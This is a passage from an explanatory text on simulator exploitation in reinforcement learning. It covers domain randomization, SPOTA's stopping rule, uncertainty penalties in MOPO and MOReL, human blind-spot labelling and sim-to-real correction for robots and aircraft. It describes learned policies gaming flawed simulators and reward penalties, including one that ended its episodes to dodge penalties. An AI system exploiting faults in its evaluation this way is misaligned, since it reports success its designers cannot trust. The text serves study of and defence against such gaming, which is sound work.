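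The penalty for failure matters as much as the number of variants. If there is no penalty when the trick fails, c is zero, and the trick still gains a point on average when it works in only 5 per cent of the variants. A policy with a memory may be able to reduce the penalty to zero by trying the trick, observing whether it worked and abandoning it if it didn't. Randomization would then teach the policy to test for the fault. On a real robot, such a policy might lose only the time spent on the test, unless the test itself did damage.

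Designers can be stricter by training on the worst variants. EPOpt, which Muratore and colleagues used for comparison, trained on the worst fifth in their experiments. Suppose the trick above works in 85 per cent of the variants and gains 15.5 points on the overall average. In the worst fifth, it fails in three cases out of four and loses 2.5 points on average, so EPOpt would reject it. The learner can still exploit a fault common to all the variants, because doing so raises its score in the worst ones too.

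### SPOTA's stopping rule

Randomization doesn't settle how many simulator variants a policy needs to train on. SPOTA, an algorithm by Muratore and colleagues, tests whether a policy has trained on enough of them. It first trains a candidate policy on a few randomly drawn simulators. It then trains 20 reference policies, each starting from the candidate and using a newly drawn set of simulators. It compares the candidate with each reference in the simulators where that reference trained, giving both the same starting positions and sensor noise. If the references do much better, the candidate was fitted too closely to its own simulators.

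The average difference estimates the optimality gap, which is how far the candidate falls short of the best policy. SPOTA resamples the differences 1,000 times to get an upper limit on the gap that should hold with about 95 per cent confidence. Training stops if the limit is below a threshold the designer chose. Otherwise, SPOTA draws more simulators and trains a new candidate.

Muratore and colleagues tested the method on a ball-balancer, which tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre, and a cart-pole, which moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They set the thresholds at 50 points for the ball-balancer and 60 for the cart-pole. The highest possible returns at their discount factor of 0.999 are about 865 and 918 points, so they accepted a shortfall of around 6 per cent in each case. The final limits were 46.42 and 55.14 points, both below the thresholds.

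They then ran the policies on the real machines without further training, 40 times each on the ball-balancer and ten times each on the cart-pole. Policies trained in a single simulator had solved both tasks in simulation, but they failed in all but two runs on the real ball-balancer and in every run on the real cart-pole. All the policies had trained with noisy sensor readings, so sensor noise alone was not enough to make them transfer. Policies from SPOTA and EPOpt mostly succeeded. This is good evidence for randomization but weaker evidence for the stopping rule, because EPOpt transferred without it. Every policy lost more performance on the cart-pole, which Muratore and colleagues attributed to a worn plastic gear that the simulator left out.

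A low limit can also mislead. The reference policies start from the candidate, so a weak training algorithm may barely improve on it and make a poor candidate look nearly optimal. If every simulator contains the same bug, the candidate and the references can all exploit it, which also keeps the gap between them small. The rule also requires a lot of extra simulation, since at the reported settings only about a fifth of the simulated experience trains the policy that ends up on the machine.

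### Charging the learner for uncertainty

Methods for learned world models can reduce the reward directly wherever the model may be wrong. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) took this approach in *MOPO*. They train several neural networks on the same recordings and replace the predicted reward r̂ with

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a).

Here u is an estimate of the model's uncertainty about what follows action a in state s, and λ sets how heavily that uncertainty is penalized. MOPO takes u from the network that is least certain of its own prediction. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020) compares the networks' predictions with one another. If any two differ by more than a threshold, MOReL ends the imagined episode with a large penalty, which in effect forbids that region.

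The table gives invented figures for three actions.

| Action | Predicted reward | Uncertainty (u) | Penalized reward, λ = 1 | Penalized reward, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Exploit, with the models unsure | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Exploit, with the models in agreement | 3.0 | 0.05 | 2.95 | 2.9 |

The learner still chooses the exploit on which the models' predictions differ when λ is 1, but it chooses the familiar action when λ is 2. No reasonable λ would remove the last exploit, because the models all make nearly the same wrong prediction, and λ multiplies the difference between their predictions, which is almost zero.

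Large enough penalties guarantee that a policy can't score above its real return by exploiting the model's errors. Let J(π) be the real return of policy π and P(π) the total penalty it collects in the model, and suppose that the model's error in the policy's return is never larger than P(π). The penalized score, which is the model's return minus P(π), then never exceeds J(π) and falls below it by at most 2P(π). The policy with the highest penalized score therefore has a real return of at least J(π) − 2P(π) for every policy π.

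The penalties work only if they cover the actual errors, and agreement between networks doesn't show that they do, because networks trained on the same recordings are missing the same information. The recordings of the four-legged robot contained no falls, so ten networks trained on them could all confidently predict that it stays upright. Separately written simulators are less likely to share a bug. PhysX threw the can out of its basket far more often than MuJoCo did, so penalizing a learner for disagreement between the two engines would have given it a reason to avoid that fault. Comparing engines would still not reveal an error they share, such as treating limbs as rigid.

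Penalties can also create new incentives, as when the legged-robot policy learned to end its episodes immediately. Both 2020 papers relied mainly on standard simulated robots, with one simulator standing in for reality, so their benchmark results don't show how well the methods work on a physical machine.

### Asking a person where the simulator is blind

People can supply information that all the models lack. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) give the example of a driving simulator without ambulances or fire engines. A policy trained there cannot distinguish a road with an approaching ambulance from any other road, so it drives on confidently, and more training in that simulator would not help.

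In one method, a person either demonstrates the task in the real environment or watches the policy and corrects it. Each observation provides a label for whether the policy's action was acceptable, and a classifier trained on these labels predicts which other situations are likely to be blind spots. The policy can then ask for help before acting in one. In two game environments, this method predicted blind spots better than simpler methods.

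A correction is stronger evidence than an acceptable label. If someone corrects the policy even once, the situation is a blind spot, because at least one real situation that looks the same to the policy needs a different action. Many acceptable labels can still leave a blind spot undetected. If an ambulance is present in 1 per cent of the situations that look alike to the policy, 100 independent checks would all come back acceptable 37 per cent of the time. The classifier also needs an observable feature that correlates with the missing one, such as a vehicle's size or colour.

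This gives the learner something close to a flight instructor, but like flight instruction, it works only if the person recognizes that the action is wrong. The instructors who taught the wake exercise before Flight 587 would not have corrected a trainee for using the rudder.

### Bringing in data from the real system

Tests on the real system can reveal errors that neither people nor models have detected. The simplest way to use such tests is to continue training on the real system. Jakobi and colleagues describe an earlier project by Nolfi, Miglino and Parisi, in which evolved Khepera controllers transferred badly but became robust after a few more generations on the real robot. Training entirely on the real robot is slow. According to Jakobi, one team needed 65 hours to evolve a Khepera controller that avoided collisions.

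In *The Transferability Approach*, Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013) run a few controllers from a simulated search on the real robot and measure how far its behaviour departs from the simulation. They use the results to predict the mismatch for untested controllers, and the search selects for both a high score and a low predicted mismatch. An exploit should lose its advantage once a similar one has failed on the robot. But the predictions rest on few data, and selecting for low predicted mismatch favours controllers whose mismatch the predictions underestimate. New tests during the search correct this only for the kinds of behaviour tested.

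Other methods use the real data to correct the simulator. Muratore and colleagues cite work by Hanna and Stone, who learned how to alter each action before it enters the simulator, so that the simulated result matches what the original action did on the robot. Chebotar and colleagues adjusted the range of randomized parameters until it fit the real data. In *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues recorded how a real racing drone behaved differently from their simulated one, added those differences to the simulator and trained further. Their drone won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots.

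A simulator can be fitted to match recorded data even when its physics is wrong. Suppose a robot's legs bend slightly and the simulator's legs do not. An engineer who can adjust only friction may find a value that reproduces the recorded walk, but the simulator will no longer match the robot when the next policy makes the robot run. Fitting, like fidelity testing, checks the simulator only on the behavior it covers.

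### Using the simulator only to learn how to explore

In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) accept that a policy trained in simulation may learn the wrong solution, so they use the simulator for an easier task, training a varied set of policies to collect data. They run these policies on the real robot and train the final policy on the resulting data. For example, a robot can bump into an object in various ways without the precise movements needed to push it to an exact place.

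Researchers tested two kinds of simulator-trained policy on a robot arm that had to push a puck from the centre of a surface to its edge. They trained one policy to solve the task and 15 others to explore, the latter for 20 million simulated steps. The policy trained to solve the task failed on the real arm, even with randomized friction, and further training on the arm led to a poor solution in all six attempts. When the arm learned from data collected by the exploratory policies, it succeeded in all six attempts, because those policies moved the puck more often and so produced useful data.

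The solution learned in simulation can hold back real training by keeping the robot away from the states it needs to explore. Wagenmaker and colleagues illustrate this with a task like a combination lock. The simulator is correct until almost the last step, where it sends one branch to the wrong next state. To discover the mistake, a learner has to make the same unpromising choice at every step. With 19 such steps and two choices at each, random exploration succeeds about once in 524,000 attempts. Because the simulator is accurate up to that branch, exploratory policies can be trained in it to reach the branch, then run in reality to find out where it leads.

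They also prove that, under certain conditions, the method can find a policy as close to the best as the designer likes, although the simulator's own best policy would stay well short of it. The conditions are severe. The simulator's largest error at any step must not exceed

λ* / (64dHA³),

where H is the number of steps, A the number of possible actions, d the number of features that describe the simulator's behaviour and λ* a measure of how easily policies can reach all of them. With ten steps, four actions, five features and λ* = 0.1, the permitted error is about one part in two million. The guaranteed number of real episodes grows with the sixteenth power of H, so doubling the length of a task multiplies it by 65,536. The puck experiment worked far outside anything this guarantee would cover in practice, and it is the better reason to take the method seriously.

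Because the final policy learns from real rewards, it is unlikely to retain a simulator exploit. However, the robot has to explore in reality, partly at random. Bad pushes don't damage a puck, but an aircraft near a stall would need a safety system that intervenes before exploration becomes dangerous.

### Training, finding the exploit and patching it

Many teams fix whatever error the learner exploits and train again. Amigo and colleagues went through seven such rounds with their humanoid robot, and the physicists who supplied the carbon model gave up after the second exploit. Each round removes a known error, and the learner is good at finding errors that raise the score.

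Developers who fix faults and retrain the learner cannot tell when they have fixed the last one. Suppose one serious fault remains and each training run has a 20 per cent chance of finding it. Five runs in a row would still miss it 33 per cent of the time. A fault may also stay hidden because another yields more reward, and appear only after that one is fixed. Repairs can introduce errors too. A modification to the simulator accidentally disabled the main motor of Moriarty and Miikkulainen's robot arm.

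A team can set a target success rate for the finished policy on the real system instead of requiring that no exploits remain, but checking that target takes more tests than most reports contain. The humanoid's eight successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 per cent takes about 300 attempts without a failure, and the team has to repeat them if it retrains the policy.

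Recent projects, including the X-62A missile-evasion flights, tend to combine methods, so it is hard to credit any one of them. Results with less protection are more modest. WMPO, which has no special defence against its model's errors, made a noticeable difference on only one of the two real robot arms that Jiang and colleagues used. Together with the humanoid's repairs, these 2026 results suggest that training in a faulty model can help on a particular task, provided somebody keeps checking the model against the real machine.

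### What caution costs

All of these methods except real-world exploration make the learner avoid some behaviour that would have worked. The guarantee for penalized rewards shows how much can be lost. Suppose a bold manoeuvre has a true return of 90 and collects penalties of 15, while a familiar one has a true return of 70 and penalties of 2. The bold manoeuvre may score as little as 60, while the familiar one scores at least 66. If the bold manoeuvre does score 60, the learner chooses the familiar one and gives up 20 points of true return, even though the penalties worked as intended.

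Randomization has a similar drawback. Muratore and colleagues varied even gravity, with a standard deviation of 20 per cent, so their policies had to cope with conditions that no real ball-balancer will meet. Policies trained with EPOpt performed somewhat worse under ordinary conditions but better in difficult ones such as low friction. A designer who narrows the range of variation gets a policy that performs better within that range, but takes a greater risk that the real machine lies outside it.

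Penalizing a learner for departing from recordings of pilots does the most harm where the learner has the most to offer, which is in finding manoeuvres that pilots would not try. The agent that banked right and pushed to go left found one that the recordings would hardly have contained. A learner penalized heavily for departing from them might never have tried it. In the simulator, a good new manoeuvre and an exploit can look identical, because both score well in conditions for which there are few data.

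Only evidence from outside the existing data can distinguish good manoeuvres from those that exploit simulator errors, and the easiest way to get it is to test the real system just beyond the edge of that data. If the system behaves as predicted, the designer can add the new recordings, lower the penalty in that region and let the learner go a little further. Each step takes a few minutes with a robot arm and a puck, but an aircraft requires a test flight with a crew on board, so designers of flight policies will have to leave more good manoeuvres undiscovered.
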